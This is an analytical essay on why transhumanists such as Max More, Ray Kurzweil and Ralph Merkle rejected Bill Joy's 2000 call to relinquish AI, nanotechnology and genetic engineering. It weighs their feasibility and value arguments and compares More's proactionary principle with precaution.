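# Transhumanist hopes for the singularity as a motive against halting AI

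## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the people who rejected it

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. Many of the first people to warn that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity were transhumanists who also hoped it would end ageing, bring abundance and let people become something more than human. Many of them rejected proposals to stop developing it. Some said that nobody could enforce a halt, some said that a halt would be wrong even if it worked, and many said both, so it is hard to tell how much their hopes contributed to the refusal.

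The disagreement became public in April 2000, when Bill Joy published an essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He asked the world to give up work on genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics, by which he meant intelligent machines. He called this relinquishment, meaning deliberately not developing a technology because it is too dangerous.

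### Joy's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* set Joy thinking, according to *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article from October 2000 (Dixon, 2000). Kurzweil had forecast that a personal computer would match the processing power of a human brain around 2020, and he looked forward to people merging with their machines. Joy accepted the predicted pace of progress but was repelled by the future Kurzweil welcomed. He thought industry would probably be able to build computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by 2030. He also thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", tiny machines that build with molecules, was quite likely within twenty years.

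Joy thought two features made these technologies worse than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require large facilities and rare raw materials, so for half a century only governments could make them, but individuals or small groups might be able to engineer a germ with knowledge alone. Joy called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The second feature was self-replication. A new plague spreads by itself, and self-copying assemblers could run out of control and consume the living world, an accident known as "gray goo". Joy also argued that once an intelligent robot exists, it is a small step to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

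Joy also rejected the idea of building defences instead of giving technologies up. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology, had proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, destroying dangerous replicators wherever they appeared. Joy answered that such a shield would itself be extremely dangerous, since nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune fault and attacking the biosphere. He argued that robotics and genetic engineering were also too powerful for anyone to shield against in the time available, and that even if someone managed it, developing the shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. His argument about these two technologies is less well supported, because he mostly asserted that defences against them would go wrong,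 whereas for nanotechnology he described a way it could happen.

Joy called relinquishment the only realistic remaining alternative. People would have to limit the technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he acknowledged went against a respect for free inquiry that he traced back to Aristotle.

Joy had much less to offer on how to achieve relinquishment, as Dixon remarked at the time. He pointed to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists had discussed arms control since 1957, and regretted that they had begun some fifteen years too late. He wrote of what would follow "if we could agree, as a species", and feared that without agreement an arms race would start that would be hard to end. He also conceded that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and cannot be withdrawn once released. Readers who thought his plan impossible could cite these difficulties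 from his own essay.

Joy also acknowledged that the technologies might help people. In an October 1999 talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published the next year as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he spoke of preventing and curing many diseases by altering genes, making physical goods far cheaper, and the hope of eliminating disease and poverty. He and his critics expected many of the same benefits but disagreed about how to weigh them against the danger and whether anyone could refuse them.

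### The transhumanists

The essay drew a large response. About 500 people came to a discussion at Stanford University where Joy appeared with Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The most organised reply came from the Extropy Institute, a small Californian group. On 18 May 2000 its president, the philosopher Max More, issued a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000), in which Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More joined the rebuttal.

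The movement behind the institute was about twelve years old. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 to mean humanity transcending itself while remaining human, but Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) credits More with the first definition in the modern sense. In 1988 More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, whose title Bell had coined that year as an opposite to entropy. An email list followed in 1991. More's *Extropy Institute* (1997) dates the institute's founding to 1992, but Extropy Institute's *Next Steps*, the letter that announced its closure in 2006, gives 1990. Its supporters called themselves extropians. They had a strong libertarian streak in the early years, which More later played down, and they intended to live a very long time. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997),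 a notice sent to the email list three years before Joy's essay, includes among the group's goals extending life, augmenting intelligence, moving off the planet and developing artificial intelligence, which was one of Joy's three technologies.

Many transhumanists also talked about the singularity, which here means the change expected to follow the creation of minds smarter than human ones. The statistician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that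 the human era would end shortly after. The end point is called superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the best human minds in practically every field. Transhumanists never agreed about these ideas, and Bostrom noted that some thought such a sudden change unlikely ever to happen.

Those who took the singularity most seriously soon wanted their own mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young regular on the extropians list, started one for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. In a text published for it that April, Yudkowsky (1999) described the extropians list as the closest thing it had to a parent, and recorded a complaint that the older list gave too little time to what people should do now. His next list was SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". The name comes from his idea that most people cannot think clearly about future technology too many shock levels beyond what they already know;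 level four was for the most startling material. According to the online chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the first SL4 message went out on 6 February 2000. Five weeks later, before the April cover date of Joy's *Wired* issue, a member shared a *Washington Post* article about Joy's warning, to which Greg A (2000) and others on the list could reply.

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be and remain benevolent. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Yudkowsky has campaigned to halt AI since 2023.

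These were overlapping circles of people who read and argued with one another. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a new archive of the messages, names Bostrom, Drexler, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the list's notable subscribers. Drexler, whose shield Joy rejected, gave the keynote at the Extropy Institute's conference in August 1997. In early 1998, Bostrom, a philosopher who later became one of the main academic writers on superintelligence, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce and announced it on the extropians list (Bostrom, 1998). The association was meant to give the movement a more academic footing and a home for people who didn't share the extropians' politics. The Extropy Institute also lent the server for SL4's first live chat, in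 February 2002 (Yudkowsky, 2002).

### Hope and fear in the same people

The Singularity Institute was set up by people who thought AI could kill everyone, yet it was open about its plan to build one. In September 2000 Vita-More asked on the extropians list whether the new institute meant to do research on the coming singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) replied: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." The following spring, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he described the institute's long-term purpose as implementing the singularity directly.

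Part of the explanation is that the hope and the fear both rest on the premise that minds far beyond the human will arrive within a few decades. Anyone who accepts this has reason to consider whether such minds will abolish death and whether they will abolish humanity, while someone who expects computers to remain clever calculators has no reason to believe either. Joy said in his 1999 talk that the nonfiction of Drexler, Kurzweil and Moravec presents the dangers of the new technologies alongside their potential. The link between hope and fear lasted for years. *Timeline of AI safety*, a companion chronology, describes the field's work from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism and places their separation after that.

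The shared premise also limits how much the overlap can show about motive. If nearly everyone who took the danger seriously was a transhumanist, then nearly everyone in that group who opposed a halt would be one too, whatever their reasons.

It is also unclear how frightened these people were when Joy wrote. *My recollection of how this all got started*, a memoir by someone who followed both circles, says that SL4 members argued over whether AI would be safe or dangerous by default, and that Yudkowsky took the side of danger. But the memoir was written more than twenty years later, and its writer admits that the timeline is hazy. The MIRI chronology places Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality somewhere between 2000 and 2003. If that is right, some of the early refusals to stop came from people who did not yet see the danger as they later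 would, and their views in 2003 are not reliable evidence of what they thought in the spring of 2000.

### Two kinds of reason

Joy dismissed the alternatives to relinquishment as "undesirable or unachievable or both". His critics made the same two objections to relinquishment. A feasibility reason against a halt is that nobody can achieve it, or that a failed attempt would make things worse. A value reason is that a halt would be undesirable even if people could achieve it.

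Suppose a minister proposes to close every AI laboratory in the country. An engineer gives a feasibility reason against it when he objects that laboratories abroad will carry on, so the closure would only hand the lead to people who take less care. A nurse gives a value reason when she says she would want the laboratories open even if every country agreed to shut them, because she expects AI to cure the dementia she sees on her ward. Her reason depends on how dangerous she thinks AI is. If she came to think that the laboratories would probably kill her patients along with everyone else, she might change her mind without caring any less about dementia.

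In the spring of 2000, Max More rejected relinquishment as both unworkable and "ethically appalling" in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

In principle, two hypothetical cases can show which kind of reason a person's opposition depends on. If every government and company were certain to obey a treaty to halt AI, an engineer whose only objection was feasibility would have no reason left to refuse it, but the nurse, who hopes for cures, would still refuse. If there were no hope of cures and compliance were as uncertain as it is now, the nurse would no longer disagree with the minister, but the engineer would still think the closure was a mistake.

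Someone who firmly holds both reasons would oppose a halt on the strength of either one, so there may be no fact about which "really" moved that person. The reasons can also reinforce each other. A person who badly wants a technology may be quick to believe that nobody can stop it, and being sure that it can't be stopped gives people a strong incentive to dwell on the good it will do. Few people in 2000 wrote down how they would respond to a treaty that worked. The useful evidence comes from those who did, and from what people said later, once their estimate of the danger or of the chances of a halt had changed.

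Reasons based on values also depend on whose good counts, and the later arguments divide between two moral views. The person-affecting view, in this debate, counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, delay is bad because some of those people will die before the benefits arrive, and extinction is bad because it kills them, not because it prevents future generations. The impersonal view also counts the good of people who may or may not come to exist, so extinction is far worse than the loss of everyone now living, because it also rules out every good life that might have come later.

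## Max More's argument that relinquishment is unethical

Max More's full reply to Joy appeared on the Extropy Institute website on 7 May 2000, eleven days before the press release that advertised it. He argued first that relinquishment cannot work, and then that it would be wrong. He left for another time a third objection, that relinquishment would in practice lead to authoritarian control and still fail. The essay is useful evidence of motive because More made his practical and ethical objections separately, and wrote what he would think if relinquishment could work.

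### Why More thought relinquishment could not work

Joy had hoped that humanity might agree on what to give up. More replied that six billion people do not and will not agree to forgo technologies that offer massive benefits as well as means of attack and defence. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and Joy's ban would have to bind every company, government and hidden group in the world. More called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought coercion would turn it into a dystopia.

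He was more worried about a ban that only some people obeyed. Careful developers would stop while careless and malicious ones carried on, leaving the careful without the technology to defend themselves. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up, with better defences against nanotechnology, faster decoding of engineered germs and more thought about limiting "runaway independent superintelligent AI". He took the danger from AI more seriously than that from genetic engineering, though he remarked that AI seemed to get further away with every step towards it. His main remedy was for people to merge with machines. The faster they integrated computing into their bodies and organisations, he argued, the smaller the risk of it escaping their control.

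Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who advised Drexler's Foresight Institute, made the same point about partial bans in June 2000. In an interview extract in the institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he argued that relinquishment is useless unless it is 100 percent effective, because if it is 99.99 percent effective, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology.

The strength of Merkle's objection depends on what the percentage measures. In 2000, 0.01 percent of the world's people was about 600,000, easily enough to include a competent and malicious group. If such a group can build the weapon from knowledge alone, a nearly complete ban will not stop it. But if the weapon takes large factories or thousands of specialists, people with 0.01 percent of the world's money and equipment may need decades to build it, or may never manage to. Joy can't easily reply that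 the weapon would take such resources, because he had argued that the three technologies he feared need only knowledge. Merkle's objection therefore gets stronger the more justified Joy's fear of small groups is.

Joy's side could answer that open development gives the technology to the same malicious people, and probably sooner. Merkle therefore also has to show that defenders would gain more from it than attackers. In an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, extracted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, he argues that nanotechnology could quickly identify and block attacks, surveillance systems could spot an arms build-up, and self-copying factories could produce defences in huge quantities. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and considered the defences themselves dangerous. Nobody had built any of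 these machines, so neither man had much evidence.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, recalled a precedent for relinquishment. The United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so an American programme would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent directly counters More's fear of disarmament, because the careful party is sometimes safer if it never does the research that others would copy.

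The precedent is still weaker than Joy needed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly kept making biological weapons. Those weapons also had no commercial market, whereas Joy admitted that the commercial and military uses of his three technologies are not clearly separate. He thought verification would be difficult but not impossible. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protections for trade secrets and scientists willing to blow the whistle, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

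This part of the dispute is entirely about feasibility, as are all of Merkle's reasons in the extracts. The extracts don't show what he would have thought of a ban that was 100 percent effective. He thought the danger was real, and he later told CoinDesk (2016) that technology was letting smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, which is close to Joy's worry.

### The moral argument

More did not set out the second part of his essay in steps, but his reasoning comes to this:

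1. The technologies Joy wanted to stop offer cures for disease and, eventually, for ageing.
2. Until those cures arrive, billions of people will go on suffering and dying.
3. Relinquishment would prevent the cures or put them off.
4. It is wrong to let people suffer and die when one could help them, unless doing so secures something more important.
5. Relinquishment would secure nothing more important, because it has almost no chance of working and a partial version would increase the danger.
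6. So relinquishment is wrong.

Joy could not easily deny premise 1, since he expected many of the same benefits. It is less clear when they would come. More thought that people "not too far in the future" would look back with horror on the acceptance of ageing. He has since become more cautious. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More doubts current kinds of AI will solve ageing in the immediate future and expects regulation and culture to slow the adoption of new technology. Timing matters most on the person-affecting view, because a cure that arrives after everyone now living has died would not benefit them. On the impersonal view, its benefits to later people would still count in full.

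Premise 2 is hardly in doubt, but More described it in terms of extinction. He wrote that he too worried about the extinction of human beings and saw it happening every day, one person at a time. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and complained that crowds protested against modified crops but never marched for anti-ageing research. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he made a similar argument in a January 2026 debate with Yudkowsky, stressing the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities), since everyone is dying of ageing and it could help.

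On the person-affecting view, the comparison is fair. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but ageing will kill nearly all of them within about a century anyway, so the difference is the years of life they would lose. On the impersonal view, the comparison fails because only extinction would end humanity's future. More did not say which view he held. In his image he counts individual deaths, but the progress he praised elsewhere in the essay needs a lasting civilisation.

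Premise 3 depends on how much Joy wanted to give up. More wrote "too bad" for people regaining their hearing and sight through implants, but a halt to research would leave existing implants working, so the people harmed would be patients waiting for better ones. Joy was unclear about how much research he wanted to stop. He named three whole fields, but he wrote of limiting the technologies "that are too dangerous" and described his main concern about genetic engineering as a narrow one, the power to create a plague. He approved of "golden rice", a crop engineered to contain vitamins, if its developers took proper care. If only the most dangerous research stopped, researchers might still develop many of the cures.

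Most people would accept some version of premise 4. More wanted a strong version, and accused anyone who held back of "complicity in the face of entropy and death". That charge is harsh on a scientist who chooses other work, but more reasonable against a government that forbids willing scientists to look for a cure, as Joy's proposal would have required. Joy could accept the premise and rely on its exception, since he thought relinquishment would secure the survival of the species.

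The remaining premise, premise 5, is about feasibility rather than morality. More put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero". A policy that does serious harm and has almost no chance of doing any good is a bad policy whatever one thinks of transhumanism, and a doctor with no interest in becoming posthuman could reject it for that reason. If a treaty would work, however, premise 5 would be false, and More would have to weigh the deaths from continued disease against the extinction that the treaty might prevent. So the argument in this form can't show that he would have rejected an effective ban.

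### Turning down better odds of survival

Later in the essay, More called mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", citing Nietzsche's idea that man is something to be overcome. "Even if, contrary to my view, relinquishment improved our odds of survival", he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value free inquiry and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He had already made clear that he was one of those people. He thought Joy valued safety, stability and caution above all, while he himself valued the relief of suffering, challenge and the drive to transcend human limits.

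Statements like this are rare. Max More rejected relinquishment even on the assumption that it would do what Joy wanted, so its supposed infeasibility can't explain his rejection. He also appealed to distinctively transhumanist values, since the sentence is about knowledge and progress and does not mention the sick. And he wrote it during the dispute, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of their earlier views.

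More did not say how large an improvement in the odds of survival he would turn down. Refusing to raise them from 90 to 91 percent is very different from refusing to raise them from 10 to 90. "Not the most ethical choice" is also milder than "ethically appalling", his verdict at the start of the essay. He was writing a polemic for an advocacy group, and he could easily make the concession because he was sure the case would never arise. Faced with a real treaty and a high risk of extinction, he might have answered differently. This single sentence is good evidence that he would have accepted some extra risk of extinction for the sake of progress, but it is not evidence about other extropians.

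Max More accepted some caution. He ended by urging readers to check their flight equipment before take-off. In a 2023 comment on Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, he pointed out that the safeguards he favoured would slow AI down compared with doing nothing.

An obvious objection is that nobody can pursue knowledge after going extinct, so anyone who values progress has to value survival too. This is true, but it doesn't make More's position incoherent. Let p be the chance that humanity survives if it develops the technologies, and q the higher chance if it gives them up. Let V be the value of a future in which people have transformed themselves, and v the value of one in which they survive roughly as they are. Ignoring futures in which humanity dies out, going ahead has the higher expected value when

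pV > qv, or equivalently V/v > q/p.

Joy cited an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent. If the risk is exactly 30 percent and relinquishment would remove all of it, the chance of survival is 0.7 without relinquishment (p) and 1 with it (q), so q/p is about 1.43. Anyone who thought a transformed future would be one and a half times as good as an ordinary one would go ahead. Someone who hopes for centuries of healthy life and a far greater mind might well value it more highly than that, and could therefore accept Joy's figure but reject his conclusion. If the chance of survival without relinquishment were only 10 percent, the transformed future would have to be more than ten times as good to justify going ahead.

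Joy could answer this argument too, since he doubted that V was large. He thought it likely that people who downloaded their minds into machines would no longer be themselves, or even human, in which case the transformed future might be worth less than the ordinary one. He also questioned whether near immortality was the right utopia, and preferred one founded on fraternity. More's bet also raises a problem of consent, because it would stake the lives of billions of people who had agreed to neither his plan nor Joy's.

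The calculation also depends on relinquishment being permanent. If humanity could stop for fifty years, learn how to develop the technologies safely and then continue, it might get both the better odds and most of the transformed future. People who died in the meantime would miss that future, but humanity's progress would only be delayed. Joy proposed no end date, and More did not discuss a temporary halt.

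### Was Joy's argument a Pascal's Wager?

More also compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's Wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even if reason cannot settle whether God exists, belief is the better bet, because the believer risks little and may gain an eternity in heaven. More thought Joy was making the same kind of bet, with extinction in place of hell and relinquishment in place of belief. He granted that relinquishment would be "the rational and moral choice" if it greatly reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice. But he objected that Joy had made the bet look better than it was by exaggerating the chance of success and ignoring the sacrifice.

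The comparison fails in one important way. Pascal's argument is usually faulted for letting an infinite prize outweigh everything else, however improbable the prize is. Joy's argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss or a tiny probability. More conceded that extinction is not as bad as eternity in hell, and he described Joy as thinking extinction highly probable. People insure their houses against risks far smaller than 30 percent without relying on Pascal's reasoning.

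Another standard objection to Pascal applies better to Joy's argument. There may be many possible gods, and worshipping one could anger another, so the believer also risks damnation. Similarly, if partial relinquishment leaves the most dangerous technologies to the most dangerous people, relinquishment could also end in extinction. But this objection adds nothing to More's earlier claim about disarmament and is no stronger than that claim.

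More was right to count the people whom relinquishment might leave without a cure. Joy had mentioned cures earlier, but he left them out when he asked whether it was worth risking destruction "to gain yet more knowledge and yet more things". A fair comparison also needs a figure for the risk of going ahead, which More never gave.

More's concession about a relinquishment that was effective and required little sacrifice helps us interpret what he wrote about survival. He could accept giving up technologies under some conditions, but he thought Joy's version would sacrifice something of enormous value, a judgement that reflected his transhumanism.

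### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil was closer to Joy's position than More was. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up broad fields such as nanotechnology, and offered both kinds of reason.

More argued that relinquishment was unethical because it would deny people the benefits of technology. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the science. He also observed that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live with today's nuclear arsenals, yet few people in 2000 would have wanted to return to the poverty and disease of that time. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because people can say a gamble was worth taking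 only if they survived it.

More argued that relinquishment was not feasible because nanotechnology comes from an industry-wide trend towards smaller parts, so there is no single project to stop, and because a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He added that relinquishment would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. This argument is mostly about competition. A country that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but if all countries stopped, none would fall behind, although all might be poorer than if they had continued.

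Kurzweil suggested "fine-grained" relinquishment in place of Joy's proposal, which means giving up particular dangerous capabilities while the rest of the field continues. His examples were a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Under Merkle's "broadcast architecture", each machine would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technological "immune systems" and computer-assisted surveillance. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. Joy could reply that people learned to fight viruses by suffering many attacks, and that they might not get a second chance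 with a replicator able to destroy the biosphere.

Fine-grained relinquishment works only if people can separate a technology's dangers from its benefits. Kurzweil had quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", on the impossibility of removing the bad parts of technology and keeping the good ones, and had agreed that the two are deeply entangled, which made his own position harder to defend. Separation seems possible in nanotechnology, since a machine that cannot copy itself unaided might still do useful work. But Kurzweil admitted that the broadcast architecture was impossible in biology, and he gave no example for AI. The obvious candidate would be a rule against machines more intelligent than people, but it would forbid what many transhumanists were hoping for. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) later proposed a similar limit, under which people would not build artificial general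 intelligence or superintelligence and would build other kinds of AI instead.

The support for narrow bans is also evidence of motive. Merkle's arithmetic applies to these bans too, because 0.01 percent of developers could ignore a rule against self-copying machines. More acknowledged that less cautious developers would refuse even fine-grained restraint, yet he still saw a place for it, and Merkle had designed one of the safeguards. Evidently, imperfect compliance was not enough to make them reject a restriction that gave up few benefits. This is partly because a narrow rule can prevent accidents among the people who follow it, even if it doesn't stop malicious use. But it probably also mattered that relinquishment would give up more, and how much more depended on what they hoped the technologies would bring.

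Kurzweil's later record fits this reading. In the *New York Times* article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 million people. They admitted that the genome would be hard to "un-publish", but they still called for international agreements to limit such publications. They argued that little would be lost, because scientists could publish specific findings and share the full sequence only under suitable security assurances.

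In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought that its criterion was too vague, that those who paused might fall far behind those who refused, and that AI promised tremendous benefits in medicine and other fields. He wanted a "more tailored" approach. A precise threshold and a treaty that everyone obeyed would have met his first two objections, but would not have answered his point about AI's benefits.

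## The proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution

More's reply to Joy addressed one proposal. Four years later he wrote the proactionary principle, a general rule for deciding whether to restrict any technology. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which was already part of many environmental treaties and regulations. Followers of one principle would want different evidence than followers of the other before accepting a restriction as large as a halt to AI.

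### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no single agreed wording, but its versions all allow people to act against a possible harm before scientists have established that it is real. The weak form covers only serious or irreversible harm. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, governments facing such a threat may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong form covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. Its best-known example, the Wingspread Statement of the late 1990s, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

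In *The Proactionary Principle*, More distinguished these forms but rejected both. He also quoted, without naming a source, a much stricter version that would permit no new technology until somebody had proved scientifically that it would do no harm. Nobody can prove that about any technology. More thought precaution would have deprived people of chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays, but these examples, his most striking, count mainly against the stricter version. The Rio wording only rules out one excuse for inaction, so it would not have blocked any of them by itself.

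In his chapter of More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Max More argued that the precautionary principle would stop all progress if people took it literally, and that otherwise they would have to apply it selectively, which would give regulators arbitrary power. That is a reasonable worry about a vague rule, but his own proactionary principle uses the phrase "significant probability", which is also vague.

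### More's principle and its versions

The principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held online in February 2004. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) targeted *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council, and the use of precaution to turn people against biotechnology. It did not mention AI. Natasha Vita-More, who chaired the summit, said that no one had the right to tell her she must go into old age "crippled or senile". Kurzweil and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey were among the ten keynote participants. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, a post on a website that campaigns for longer lives, equated precaution with relinquishment and blamed it for millions of avoidable deaths. More wrote the principle as a general rule, but he and his supporters were mostly thinking about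 medicine.

The 2004 text begins by calling people's freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Its seven component rules are, in substance:

1. Anyone who proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. Decision-makers should judge risks by the available science, allowing for common biases, and not by popular perception.
3. They should deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
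4. They should treat natural and technological risks alike, and count a technology's benefits in full.
5. They should estimate what people lose when they abandon a technology, including the costs and risks of the substitutes.
6. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", make allowance for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion.
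7. When choosing among restrictions, they should put human and other intelligent life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones.

More kept revising the principle. In version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he promised nine rules but listed ten. Most of the additions were about procedure, such as using a devil's advocate and setting a date to reconsider each decision. That November, in a message to the extropians' email list also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he asked for comments on a draft that added respect for the different trade-offs people make. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* he added the slogan "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open", required restrictions to be as narrow as possible while still working,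 and dropped the ranking of intelligent life above other species. By 2013 he had reduced the list to five "Pro-Actions" and added that those responsible for harm should pay for it.

Every version of the principle kept the three parts that matter most for AI: the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, the preference for addressing proven threats over hypothetical ones, and the condition about probability and severity. A blogger at Econlib (2007), who had already defended "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters", picked out the rule on hypothetical threats as one of the best.

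### Costs on both sides

The main idea is that a restriction has costs too. Let p be the probability that a technology causes some harm, H the size of that harm, and r the share of the risk that a restriction would remove. Let L be the benefits people lose because of the restriction, and K its other costs, including any new dangers it creates. The restriction is worth having if

rpH > L + K.

More complained that precautionary regulators consider p and H but treat L and K as zero. Someone with no interest in transhumanism could agree with him. But transhumanist hopes can still affect the result, even though the rule does not mention them, because a person who expects a technology to cure ageing will put a far higher value on L than someone who expects slightly better telephones. Two people can therefore apply the rule honestly and reach different answers.

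When nobody knows the size of an activity's risks and benefits, the burden of proof decides whether it continues. Strong precaution would stop the activity, while More's principle would let it continue. More (2006) described the principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. That is true of how it weighs risks and benefits, but its burden of proof favors innovation, because whoever bears the burden loses when evidence is missing. He was more accurate in his 2023 comment on Wood, where he wrote that the principle starts from "a presumption favoring freedom to innovate".

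He defended this presumption by arguing that, under precaution, activists need only raise a question about possible harm, and inventors must then spend time and money answering it. The counterargument is that developers usually know most about their product and profit from selling it, so if regulators had to prove that it was dangerous, a company could protect itself by not looking for problems.

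### A drug, a crop and a chance of extinction

A new heart drug might save 10,000 lives a year but have unknown side effects. A regulator who demanded proof of complete safety would never approve it. More pointed out that even penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs. Under his principle, the regulator would count both the 10,000 people who die during each year of testing and the patients a bad drug might kill. This count will often favor testing, because trials on a few hundred volunteers can reveal a harm that would otherwise reach thousands. The principle's burden of proof fits this case less well, because taken literally it would keep the drug on sale until somebody showed it was dangerous. More's best suggestion here is to restrict narrowly. A drug that causes birth defects may be very useful to people who aren't pregnant, so a warning may be better than a ban.

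More's proactionary principle is most convincing when applied to genetically modified crops. Under strong precaution, a crop's threat to the environment is enough to justify measures against it, even if conventional farming does as much damage. More (2006) wanted regulators to compare the two, and observed that natural fertilisers can cause run-off that some engineered crops reduce. A country where many children lack vitamins might also reasonably accept more environmental risk than a rich one. A supporter of weak precaution could reply that genes may spread irreversibly to wild plants, but the damage would probably be local, and trial plots could give some warning of it.

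If a technology has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is eight million. Strong precaution would stop the technology until its developers had shown it was safe. Weak precaution would justify cost-effective measures but wouldn't specify which ones.

More's rules conflict when applied to a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. He never said whether that is a "significant probability". If it isn't, then under his rules decision-makers should not even consider a restriction, however severe the harm. He ranked proven threats above hypothetical ones and irreversible threats above temporary ones, but this threat is both hypothetical and irreversible. He also wanted measures with the highest "expectation value", meaning value weighted by probability, while giving priority to more certain threats. The extinction threat has an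 expected death toll 8,000 times that of a threat certain to kill 1,000 people, yet the certain threat would come first on grounds of certainty. Expected value already includes probability, so giving certainty extra weight counts probability twice.

Decision-makers who used expected value alone might still go ahead. On the person-affecting view, a technology that saved more than eight million lives would be worth the risk. Bostrom came to put safety before speed because extinction is far worse on the impersonal view.

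### Learning from mistakes

Max More wanted people to learn "by acting" as well as by looking ahead. Doctors can withdraw a harmful drug and farmers can stop planting a harmful crop, and both will know more the next time. This kind of learning requires survivors, so it cannot work for a mistake that kills everyone.

This objection was familiar among transhumanists. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that people have learned to handle danger by trial and error, from repeated disasters such as earthquakes, epidemics and the Chernobyl accident, none of which ended humanity. He thought that people had therefore developed no biological or cultural mechanisms for managing existential risks, which threaten extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Wood made a similar objection to More in 2023, arguing that regulators should let people make mistakes that cause local harm,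 but needed a different approach where a mistake could cause global "ruin".

More had offered two replies in the 2013 chapter. The first was that a change said to be irreversible may not be, and may not matter even if it is. This is a good reply to worries about many crops, but not to worries about extinction. The second repeated his warning to Joy that stopping would leave careful people without defences, in this case against engineered "superbugs". He also mentioned natural dangers such as asteroids.

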